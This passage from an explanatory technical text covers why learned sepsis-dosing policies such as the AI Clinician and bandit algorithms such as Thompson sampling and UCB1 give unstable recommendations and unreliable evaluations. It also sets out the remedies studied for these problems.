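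Refitting remains useful for finding instability. If predictions change substantially in 30% of comparisons, ten independent comparisons will include at least one such change 97% of the time. Finding no large change in ten comparisons is much weaker evidence of stability, because it rules out only a probability of change above 26%, with 95% confidence.

The flaw in the proof is contrived, and a hospital that refits its own logistic regression on bootstrap samples has no reason to suspect a secret trigger value. The refits are good evidence because the hospital knows how the method works. A regulator who has only a supplier's description of an algorithm cannot assume that it has no such trigger, and would need access to the code or a proof of stability.

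## Sepsis treatment policies: how modelling choices change the recommended dose

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the body's organs. In intensive care, doctors keep up a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can harm the heart and circulation. Guidelines do not specify the right doses for an individual patient, and practice varies widely.

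Several research groups have tried to learn a better dosing policy from hospital records using reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow. The groups have only records of what doctors chose, whereas the text-message company had a randomised experiment. Each patient may also receive a dozen or more doses before the outcome is known.

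### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known learned policy for treating sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They trained it on 17,083 admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston, using a Markov decision process.

1. Split each patient's record, which covers up to 72 hours, into 4-hour steps with 48 variables each.
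2. Group the steps into 750 clusters with similar measurements. Each cluster is a state.
3. Divide the doses of each drug into five levels, the lowest being no drug. The two drugs together give 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The counts give an estimate of P(s′ | s, a).
5. Assign a reward of +100 at the end if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step.

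Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from choosing action a in state s and the best available actions afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′) + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)],

where r(s′) is the reward for reaching state s′. The AI Clinician recommends the action with the highest Q in the patient's current state.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such models with different clusterings and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value in held-out patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, with survival in hospital as the outcome. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas the doctors gave them 17% of the time, and it recommended less fluid on average.

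Values like these are easier to judge when converted to death rates. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) did this for a similar sepsis policy. Patients in the Boston data had about 14 steps on average. If the other hospitals' records were about as long, a policy under which everybody survived would score about 87. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the actual 16.4%. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1.5%. Better doses of two drugs are unlikely to prevent nine in ten deaths, so the estimate is probably much too high.

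### Why a few patients carry the estimate

The 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation by importance weighting. In the text-message experiment, the analyst counted each matching user twice because half of all users got each treatment. With a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If π_e is the policy under evaluation and π_b the doctors' policy, a patient's weight is

w = Π_t π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

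where a_t is the action the doctors took at step t. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards.

If the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient's weight is zero unless the doctors chose the recommended dose every time. If they choose it half the time, independently at each of 14 steps, only one patient in 16,384 has a weight above zero, or about one in the whole Boston dataset.

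To avoid zero weights, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over the remaining 24 actions. Each of those actions has a probability of about 0.0004, so a single departure from the recommended dose typically divides a patient's weight by more than 2,000. The average therefore still depends mostly on patients whose doctors followed the policy at almost every step.

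A common measure of the problem is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

In a dataset of 1,000 patients, if 10 have a weight of 100 and 990 have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is 12. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as Komorowski and colleagues did, makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains this trade-off.

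A policy's estimated value may also depend on unusual patients. In a critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the doctors did. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replied that the estimate for such a policy rests on patients who received neither drug, who are the healthiest. It argued that the AI Clinician's estimate does not have this flaw, since its policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do. That may be right, but an estimator that usually ranks withholding both drugs above doctors' treatment is weak evidence for any policy.

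Gottesman and colleagues tested several estimators on 19,275 sepsis patients, using 750 states and 50 random splits of the data. Estimates without normalised weights spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100. The learned policy scored slightly higher than the doctors under one estimator that combined weights with a model, but not under one that used weights alone.

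One way to find such weaknesses is to remove each record in turn and see how much the estimated value changes. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) derives formulas that give the change without refitting the model each time. Doctors then review the most influential records. If a record contains a measurement error, the analyst can remove it and recalculate, or declare the estimate unreliable. The method applies the idea behind leave-one-out stability to evaluating a policy instead of training it. It cannot detect an error that many records share.

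### Changing one modelling choice at a time

The AI Clinician defines its states using a clustering algorithm with a random starting point. In their 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues trained a simpler policy with 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering four times with new seeds. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the original policy 26% of the time. When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Two policies that each chose uniformly and independently at random among the 25 actions would agree 4% of the time.

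In a related check, Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy with 500 different clusterings. The AI Clinician's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66% of the clusterings, so the same policy had no clear advantage in the other 34%.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, studied such choices systematically, using records of 7,956 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. They used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) from a summary of the patient's history. Their baseline model had 1-hour steps and included past doses in the state. An LSTM, another neural network, summarised the history. The reward at each step was the fall in the log-odds of death within 30 days, estimated by a separate prediction model. For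 example, a fall in risk from 30% to 20% gave a reward of 0.54.

They then changed one choice at a time and compared how often each policy recommended each of the 25 actions for the patients in the test set.

| Change from the baseline | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|
| Past treatment left out of the state | Average vasopressor dose 1.6 to 1.8 times as high, average fluid dose 1.7 to 3.1 times as high |
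| 4-hour steps | Vasopressors recommended 40% more often, fluids alone 34% less often |
| Reward based on long-term outcomes | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time |
| GRU network instead of the LSTM | Fluids recommended more often |
| New random seed | Similar fluid doses but different vasopressor doses |

Only the first change has a clear right answer, which is to include past doses in the state. Suppose two patients have the same measurements, but one has already received a lot of fluid. Doctors are likely to give that patient less additional fluid, and that patient is also likely to do worse. If the state omits past doses, giving less fluid appears to lead to worse outcomes. Lu and colleagues found that policies trained without past doses recommended vasopressors or fluids at every step, which would clearly be harmful. All three earlier studies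 that used deep Q-networks for sepsis left out past treatment.

The other choices are harder to settle. Shorter steps follow the patient's condition more closely, but they require the algorithm to learn more decisions from the same number of patients. LSTM and GRU networks perform about equally well on many tasks, and there is no known medical reason to prefer either. The effect of step length also depended on the network. Changing from 1-hour to 4-hour steps mainly increased high vasopressor doses with the LSTM, but high fluid doses with the GRU.

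Lu and colleagues compared overall frequencies, which, like average losses, can hide disagreement about individuals. However, they represented each setting by the best of only five training runs, so part of the difference between settings could come from the seed.

### Near ties and rarely tried treatments

Policies trained with different seeds had similar estimated values even though they recommended different doses. One explanation is that several doses are almost equally good. Suppose two doses have true values of 60 and 59 on the AI Clinician's scale, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Then 44% of refits recommend the worse dose, and the decision flip rate is 49%. The worse dose lowers the value by only one point, or half a percentage point of survival.

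Similar estimates do not prove that the true values are similar, so instability may do more harm in other near ties than in this one. When an estimate depends on a small number of patients, it may be too imprecise to separate a good policy from a bad one. Lu and colleagues concluded that the algorithm provided no way to determine which of its very different policies was better.

The algorithm also tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. If 25 actions are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate is about 10 points too high on average. The equation for Q uses the highest estimate in the next state, so the overestimate passes back to earlier steps. Lu and colleagues reduce this effect by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another.

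Rarely tried treatments are the most likely to look better than they are. Suppose 80% of patients survive with the usual dose and 75% with a rare one that only 16 patients received. There is a 40% chance that at least 13 of the 16 survived, making the rare dose look better than the usual one. With ten such rare doses, there is a 99% chance that at least one looks better. The AI Clinician leaves out transitions seen fewer than five times, but this gives only limited protection. In 237 of its 750 states, at most 5% of doctors had chosen the action the AI Clinician recommends, according to figures in the 2019 reply by Komorowski and colleagues.

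A neural network produces an estimate even for a treatment that nobody received. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that something untried might be better. Lu and colleagues' policies likewise rarely recommended maximum doses for high-risk patients, although doctors often used them. The policies were also five to seven times as likely as doctors to choose vasopressors for patients with little organ damage.

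Even the list of available actions can distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but could choose only one treatment. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

### When random doses appear to win

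*Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on the Boston sepsis data. Luo, Pan and colleagues compared learned policies with simple baselines that many earlier studies had omitted, including random doses and the maximum dose of both drugs for every patient. In one set of tests, the reward at each step was a penalty that rose with the patient's score on a standard hospital warning scale, plus another penalty for death, so values closer to zero are better.

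| Policy | Importance weighting | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

The last three methods were designed for learning from fixed records. With importance weighting, random doses scored higher than all three, and higher than the average of −4.39 in the patients' actual records. With the doubly robust method, which uses importance weights to correct a model of the policy's value, giving everybody the maximum dose came second. The two evaluation methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, but their estimates differ by far more than most of the policies do. These results show that a policy can score higher than doctors on these measures without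 being any good, so they are not evidence for random or maximum doses.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) examined step length more carefully than Lu and colleagues had. Sun and Tang used the same 18,377 intensive care stays for every step length and defined the doses so that policies with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours could be evaluated on the same data. Their reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is its survival rate in per cent.

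Shorter steps made evaluation harder, because a policy with more decisions has more chances to depart from what the doctors did. In a test set of roughly 2,760 stays, one policy with 1-hour steps had an effective sample size of 48 on 1-hour data, while one with 8-hour steps had 306 on 8-hour data. Among the candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was small, and fell as the sample size grew. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that can be tested against very few patients' records.

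Sun and Tang concluded that time steps of 1 or 2 hours gave the best and most stable results, provided that training and evaluation used the same nearest-neighbour model of the doctors' behaviour. The pattern changed when training used a neural network instead. The policies' advantage over doctors was also slight. Of 16 importance-weighted results for the nearest-neighbour version, only one had a 95% interval entirely above the doctors' 94.09%, and its lower end was 94.12%. Many of the policies scored higher than the doctors but recommended substantially different doses.

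### When several analyses share an error

A sensitivity analysis changes modelling assumptions to see whether a result survives. It can expose a fragile result, but agreement between the versions is reassuring only if they do not share the same error. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) gives an example that uses data on 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry. The study examines which combination of drugs, mainly to prevent new blood clots, doctors should prescribe after a stroke, and it includes five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs.

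Importance weighting was useless because it left an effective sample size of about 94 patients, so Rhee mainly used fitted Q-evaluation. This method estimates Q for a fixed policy by repeated regression. In each round, the regression model predicts the reward plus the previous round's estimate for the next state. The method uses all the patients, but its accuracy depends on how well the model fits.

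The rewards used a disability scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). In some designs, Rhee used a separate model to predict disability from the patient's condition before treatment, then subtracted that prediction. The table shows the estimated gain over doctors for policies trained with conservative Q-learning, where 0.167 equals one point on the disability scale.

| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
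|---|---|---|
| Disability after 3 months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability after 1 year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability after 3 months, minus prediction | +0.0033 | 0.13 |
| The same, with early deterioration minus its prediction | +0.0025 | 0.29 |
| Disability after 1 year, minus prediction | −0.0004 | 0.84 |

An analyst who tried only the first three rewards would have found a gain every time. Rhee's explanation is that these rewards mostly measure how ill the patients were to begin with, and that the evaluation wrongly counts part of this as an effect of treatment.

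Subtracting predicted disability from the reward is a good test because it should make no difference. Let x₀ be a patient's condition before treatment and f(x₀) the predicted disability. Patients start with the same x₀ under every policy, so subtracting f(x₀) changes every policy's true value by the same amount. The best policy and its true advantage over doctors stay the same. If the rest of the reward is unchanged, a gain that disappears after the subtraction must come largely from errors in learning or evaluation. The 1-year rewards come closest to this comparison, and with them the gain disappeared completely.

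The E-value, a standard check for hidden bias, did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. For the second reward it was 18.37, which looks very reassuring. But the bias did not require an unrecorded factor, because it came from severity, which the registry had recorded and the evaluation had failed to separate from treatment.

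The misleading agreement was between reward designs that all used the same algorithm. When Rhee compared the five families of algorithms on a common reward, none showed a gain over doctors. The p-values in the table also probably overstate the evidence, because they treat 15 results from overlapping training sets as independent. Subtracting the prediction may also have removed some of the real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. Even so, the largest three-month gain was only 0.06 points on the disability scale, too small to matter to a patient.

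### Agreement, sets of doses and staying close to practice

Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations in which policies trained under many settings recommend the same treatment. Experts could then judge whether each recommendation is plausible, and epidemiologists could estimate its effect with more stable methods. This would remove recommendations that depend on the random seed or network type. But if the policies agree as rarely as those of Gottesman and colleagues did, they would all agree in at most about a quarter of cases. Agreement would be higher if two neighbouring dose levels counted as the same.

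The stroke study shows the main weakness of this proposal. If every setting leaves out past treatment, every policy may recommend vasopressors at every step, and the filter will approve that recommendation. The settings therefore need to differ in the assumptions most likely to be wrong, and expert reviewers need to look for errors that all the settings could share.

A system could also offer doctors a set of acceptable doses. Komorowski and colleagues describe their aim in similar terms, as narrowing the range of treatments to a more rational set of choices. For example, the system could show every dose whose estimated value is within 3 points of the best. If the true values of four doses are 60, 59.5, 59 and 40, and the errors are small, most refits will show the same three doses even if the top-ranked dose changes. A dose whose estimated value is near the 3-point cutoff may still appear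 in one refit and not in the next, but the other options remain.

The width of the set matters more than it would for a single decision, because each treatment's value assumes that the best choices follow, and small losses can add up. If the doctor gives up as much as 1 point at each of 18 steps, the total loss can reach 18 points, or 9 percentage points of survival. Using a set also doesn't correct for overestimated treatments, which will be included along with the good ones.

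The remedy with the strongest mathematical support is to keep the policy close to what doctors do. One common method, which Luo and colleagues describe, subtracts a penalty for departing from the doctors' policy π_b. In each state, the policy π maximises

Σ_a π(a | s) · Q(s, a) − τ · Σ_a π(a | s) · ln( π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) · e^(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s),

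where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a refit changes every Q by at most δ, the numerator and Z(s) each change by a factor of at most e^(δ/τ), so no probability changes by a factor of more than e^(2δ/τ). As with the penalty in Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, a larger τ means more stability.

Suppose τ = 10 and doctors use two doses equally often, with estimated values of 60 and 59. The policy gives them probabilities of 52% and 48%. If a refit swaps the two values, it only swaps these probabilities, whereas a policy that always picks the highest value would switch completely to the other dose. Suppose instead that doctors use one dose 1% of the time and the other 99% of the time, and that the doses are equally good but the estimate for the rare one is 20 points too high. The error raises the rare dose's probability from 1% to 7%, whereas always picking the highest value would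 raise it to 100%.

Staying close to practice also makes evaluation more reliable, because more patients have received something like the recommended treatment. However, the penalty limits real improvements as well as errors. If the rare dose really were 20 points better, the policy would still give it only 7% of the time. The policy may also copy doctors' mistakes. Staying close to practice does not remove bias in the reward either. The false gains in the stroke study came from conservative Q-learning, which is designed to give low values to actions outside the data.

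None of these remedies replaces the others. A developer could restrict the policy to treatments that doctors use reasonably often, show a set of doses when their estimated values are close, and retrain the policy with different definitions of rewards and states to find recommendations that change. The subtraction test from the stroke study would also check for errors that these steps miss.

### Tests in hospitals

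In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Later work has examined its safety and how doctors use its advice. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the system against them in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. This kind of test does not need an estimate of survival, but it can only catch hazards that someone thought of in advance.

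Researchers have also given doctors safe and unsafe dosing advice in a physical simulation of intensive care. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* explains why doctors may not reliably filter such advice. A system that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend something unusual, and the doctor may not be able to tell an improvement from a mistake. Instability makes this harder, since an unusual dose may be due only to the random seed.

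In a first study, XP1, a team at Imperial College London ran the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", showing off-duty doctors its recommendations for real patients' data. The registry entry for Imperial's next study, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a planned bedside test in four British intensive care units, with 64 participants including both doctors and patients. The entry lists the study as not yet enrolling. The study aims to find out whether the system can run in real time, in preparation for a large randomised trial.

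Only a clinical trial can show whether the recommended doses save lives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%, the trial would need about 2,600 patients in each group. Its result would apply to the policy tested, not to a retrained version that recommends different doses.

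## Bandit algorithms: unequal treatment of equal options

Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, simulated an algorithm that chose between two options 5,000 times. Each option paid a reward of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, so neither was better. Over 20,000 runs, the number of times the algorithm picked option one spanned almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. If the algorithm had tossed a fair coin each time, the count would have been between 2,400 and 2,600 in more than 99% of runs.

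The algorithm was Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm. Bandit algorithms repeatedly pick one of several options and learn from its reward. Websites use them to choose what to show each visitor, and some clinical trials use them to assign treatments. The sepsis policies learned from a fixed set of records, but a bandit algorithm collects its own data as it runs, so an early chance result can change both its later decisions and the data it learns from.

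Developers usually judge these algorithms by their regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. If option i pays Δᵢ less than the best option on average, and the algorithm picks it Nᵢ times in T rounds, then

R = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ].

In Chen and Lu's simulation the regret is zero whatever the algorithm does, because both options have the same mean. They therefore add a second measure, allocation variability,

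S = maxᵢ sd(Nᵢ),

where sd is the standard deviation over repeated runs. If every count from 0 to 5,000 were equally likely, S would be about 1,440. For the coin toss it is 35.

### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

The physician William Thompson proposed his method in 1933. For rewards with a variance of 1, a common version works as follows.

1. Try each option once.
2. For each option, draw a random number from a normal distribution centred on its average reward so far, with variance 1/n, where n is the number of times the algorithm has picked it.
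3. Pick the option with the highest draw.
4. Observe the reward, update that option's average and count, and return to step 2.

The draws for a rarely picked option vary widely, so it sometimes wins and is picked again. As n grows, the draws stay closer to the average, and a clearly worse option rarely wins.

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms use a fixed bonus instead of a random draw. The best-known one, UCB1, picks the option with the highest value of

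μ̂ + √(2 ln T / n),

where μ̂ is the option's average reward so far. With T = 10,000, the bonus is 4.29/√n, or 0.43 after 100 picks and 0.09 after 2,500. The sum is a level that the option's true mean is unlikely to exceed. An option can win because its average is high or because the algorithm has seldom tried it.

### How early luck feeds on itself

An extreme case shows how Thompson sampling comes to favour one of two equal options. For yes-or-no rewards, the algorithm usually starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then draws from its updated beliefs. If both options always succeed, the probability that it picks option one next is

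(n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2),

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts so far. The first pick is 50:50. If it goes to option one, that option's chance rises to 2/3, and after a second pick to 3/4. The favourite keeps gaining because the algorithm is more certain that it is good. Over 5,000 rounds, every count from 0 to 5,000 is exactly equally likely.

With noisy rewards, luck also affects the averages. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, give the probability of picking option one when rewards have a variance of 1:

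Φ( (μ̂₁ − μ̂₂) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The fraction is option one's lead in standard errors. After 50 picks each, a lead of 0.2 is one standard error, and option one gets the next pick with probability 84%. After 2,500 picks each, a lead of only 0.028 has the same effect. More data makes chance leads smaller, but it makes the random draws less variable at the same rate. Meanwhile, the option that is behind gets fewer picks, so its average recovers slowly.

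UCB1 counteracts this because the bonus for a neglected option stays large, but only partly. Suppose option one's average is 0.02 higher than option two's after 10,000 rounds, which would be one standard error if the counts were equal. The two upper bounds are then equal when option one has been picked about 6,550 times and option two about 3,450. After a million rounds, a lead of one standard error would still give a split of about 63% to 37%.

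### Lai and Wei's condition

In 1982 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei stated a condition under which data from an adaptive algorithm can be analysed almost like data from an ordinary experiment. For every option there must be a non-random number n* such that

n / n* → 1 in probability, and n* → ∞, as T → ∞.

The number n* may depend on T and on the options' true means, but not on the random outcomes of a particular run. The perturbation here is a rerun of the experiment with new rewards and new random draws, and we measure how often the algorithm picks each option.

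Thompson sampling meets the stability condition when one option is best, but not when the options are equally good. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) ran it 10,000 times for T = 10,000 rounds each. When the means differed by Δ = 1, it usually picked the worse option close to 2 ln T / Δ² times, or about 18. When the means were equal, the first option's share of the picks was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across runs. UCB1 meets the condition in both cases.

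The condition matters to anyone who later estimates how good an option is. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the observed rewards and n is the sample size. It assumes that n is independent of the error in the average, but in a bandit experiment the two are related. Suppose that half of all patients recover on a certain drug. A researcher tries it on one patient and, only if that patient recovers, tries it on three more. Half the time the recorded recovery rate is 0%, and the other half it averages 62.5%. The overall average is about 31%, well below the true 50%, because the researcher stops early only when the first result is bad.

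Lai and Wei's condition controls this effect in large samples. Let ε be the noise in a single reward. The standardised error of an option's average is

√n · (μ̂ − μ) = √(n*/n) · (1/√n*) · Σ ε,

where the sum covers the rounds in which the algorithm picked that option. Under the condition, the first factor approaches 1. The rest is a sum whose variance is predictable, so a version of the central limit theorem applies and the error becomes approximately normal. Without the condition, the number of terms in the sum can depend on the noise itself, and the error need not be normal however long the experiment runs.

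Yan and Zhong measured the consequences in 5,000 simulated runs with six options, three of them equally good. With Thompson sampling, nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean clearly less than 95% of the time. In a separate test with three equal options, Thompson sampling too often led to a "significant" difference between two of them.

The averages can still be biased when an algorithm meets the condition. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) derives the main term of this bias for a class of stable algorithms that includes UCB1.

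### Why low regret makes the counts unstable

UCB1 is stable, but its worst-case regret, the highest over all possible sets of means, is not the lowest achievable. With K options it grows like √(KT ln T), while the best algorithms achieve √(KT). Statisticians call those algorithms minimax-optimal. One of them, MOSS, uses the bonus

√( max{0, ln(T/(Kn))} / n ).

*On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) proves that MOSS and eight related minimax-optimal algorithms violate Lai and Wei's condition when all options are identical. Two of the eight are close variants of MOSS, and two others, OC-UCB and ADA-UCB, shrink the bonus in different ways. The remaining four calculate their upper bounds from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For those four, the proof needs an extra assumption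 about the rewards, which holds for yes-or-no rewards. In simulations with two identical options and 10,000 rounds, confidence intervals were too narrow for all nine algorithms.

MOSS can treat equal options unequally because its bonus becomes too small late in the run. Over T rounds, an option's average can be expected to stray from its true mean by up to about √(2 ln ln T) standard errors, or 2.1 when T = 10,000. UCB1's bonus is then 4.3 standard errors, enough to outweigh a deviation of that size. With two options, the MOSS bonus is only 0.8 standard errors after an option has been picked 2,500 times, and zero after 5,000.

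The proof turns this into a scenario that has a positive probability however large T is. Partway through the run, every option except the first has an upper bound slightly below the true mean, while the first option's bound stays above that level until the end. The algorithm then picks option one in every remaining round, because the other options' bounds do not rise when they are not picked. With two options, option one gets at least 75% of the picks, although the condition requires its share to approach 50%.

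Praharaj and Khamaru left open whether some other algorithm could be both stable and minimax-optimal. Chen and Lu proved that none can. Their theorem covers every algorithm that learns at all, in the sense that its worst-case regret per round approaches zero. If R and S are the worst-case regret and worst-case allocation variability, then for large T

R · S ≥ C · T^(3/2),

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the algorithm. For T = 10,000, T^(3/2) is a million. Ignoring constants, the bound gives the following trade-off.

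| Worst-case regret | Lowest possible worst-case allocation variability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 |

The first row corresponds to a minimax-optimal algorithm, whose regret is of order √T and whose counts can vary on the largest possible scale. The last row corresponds to an algorithm that hardly learns. An algorithm that does not learn at all can take the options in turn, which makes S zero. These figures show how the two quantities scale. They are not bounds that hold at 10,000 rounds, because the theorem concerns the limit of large T and the constant in its proof is only about 0.001.

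### The intuition for the proof

A bandit algorithm chooses T times between two options whose mean rewards differ by Δ. Let g(Δ) be the expected number of times it picks the worse one. When Δ = 0, neither option is worse and each gets half the picks in expectation, so g(0) = T/2, which is 5,000 when T = 10,000.

Low regret requires g to fall quickly as the gap grows. If the worst-case regret is 100, then Δ · g(Δ) is at most 100, so at a gap of 0.04 the algorithm can pick the worse option at most 2,500 times on average. But with 2,500 to 5,000 observations of an option, it cannot reliably distinguish two gaps that differ by 1/√g, which is between 0.014 and 0.02. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.04 takes at most three steps of that size. Over those steps g has to fall by 2,500, so it falls by more than 800 in at least one of them.

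The algorithm can barely distinguish the two gaps at the ends of that step, yet its average counts for them differ by more than 800. This is possible only if the count already varies on roughly that scale from run to run. If the permitted regret is 1,000 instead, g can fall by the same amount more gradually, over gaps up to 0.4. That allows up to 29 steps, so the largest fall in a single step can be as small as about 90. Permitting ten times as much regret therefore allows the variability to be about ten times smaller.

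By the same argument, the problem is worst when the options are identical or too similar for the experiment to separate. Under a minimax-optimal algorithm, the counts vary on the scale of T for every gap up to a constant multiple of 1/√T (0.01 in this example).

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Chen and Lu also provide an algorithm, UCB-f, that can reach any point on the boundary up to logarithmic factors. It picks the option with the highest value of

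μ̂ + f(t)/√n,

where t is the current round and f is a function that the developer chooses. Setting f(t) = √(2 ln t) gives a form of UCB1. If f grows somewhat faster, at least in proportion to ln t but no faster than √t, the worst-case regret is at most of order √T · f(T) and the allocation variability at most of order T ln T / f(T). A larger f makes the bonus outweigh luck in the averages, but it also makes the algorithm try bad options more often.

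For example, f(t) = t^(1/4) · ln t makes both quantities grow like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. With T = 10,000, f is about 92, compared with 4.3 for UCB1. A lead of one standard error between equal options then produces a split of about 51% to 49% under UCB-f and 65% to 35% under UCB1. However, if one option is worse by one standard deviation of the reward, UCB-f picks it about 2,050 times and UCB1 about 17 times. The logarithmic factors omitted from the T^(3/4) rate make a large difference at this horizon.

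A platform could choose f by deciding how much it cares about uneven allocation. Chen and Lu model its total loss as R + S^ρ, where a higher ρ means that the people behind the options dislike variability more. If ρ is below 1/2, the platform should minimise regret. If ρ is above 2, it should stop learning and divide the traffic equally. At ρ = 1, the example's choice of f is close to optimal.

### Repairing Thompson sampling

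In Stable Thompson Sampling, Halder and colleagues change one line of the algorithm, multiplying the variance of each draw by a factor γ to give γ/n. For two options, this divides the lead inside Φ by √γ. In one of their simulations with 10,000 rounds, γ was about 9.7, so a lead of one standard error gives the favourite a 63% chance of the next pick instead of 84%.

When γ is large enough, random draws matter more than past luck, and the counts return towards balance. With two equal options, wide draws give each option close to a 50% chance of the next pick whatever the counts so far, so an early imbalance shrinks as a share of the total. With three or more, Yan and Zhong prove that the algorithm also actively corrects the imbalance. An option with fewer past picks has more variable draws, so it is more likely to produce the highest one.

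Halder and colleagues proved that their version satisfies Lai and Wei's condition if at most two options tie for best. Yan and Zhong extended the result to any number of ties and showed that γ may grow as slowly as the developer likes, provided it grows without limit. They also proved that a second repair works. It keeps the original variance but adds a bonus of √(2β ln T / n) to each draw, where β also grows slowly. Both repairs are forms of what bandit researchers call optimism, because they give options with little data a better chance of winning.

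The inflated version of Thompson sampling picks inferior options more often. If an option is worse by Δ, standard Thompson sampling picks it about 2 ln T / Δ² times, and the inflated version picks it about 2γ ln(T/γ) / Δ² times. With T = 10,000, Δ = 1 and γ = 9.7, the count rises from 18 to about 135. But in Halder and colleagues' simulation, the inflated version's confidence intervals had close to the intended coverage at every level from 75% to 99%. Yan and Zhong found that increasing γ well beyond about 10 added regret but hardly improved coverage.

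Other kinds of bandit algorithm face a similar trade-off. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a family of regularised algorithms is stable, but with regret higher by a logarithmic factor, possibly raised to some power. The paper's confidence intervals remain valid even if an adversary corrupts a limited amount of the data.

These repairs help analysts much more than the people behind the options. Chen and Lu prove that an algorithm whose worst-case regret is within logarithmic factors of √T must have a worst-case allocation variability within logarithmic factors of T. UCB1's counts must vary by at least the order of T/√(ln T) in the worst case. This shrinks to zero relative to T, as Lai and Wei's condition requires, but slowly, since √(ln T) is only 3 for ten thousand rounds and 5.3 for a trillion. Chen and Lu call UCB1 nearly unstable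 in the worst case, and cite simulations in which its standardised errors were still clearly not normal after 100,000 rounds.

### Rare disasters when one option is better

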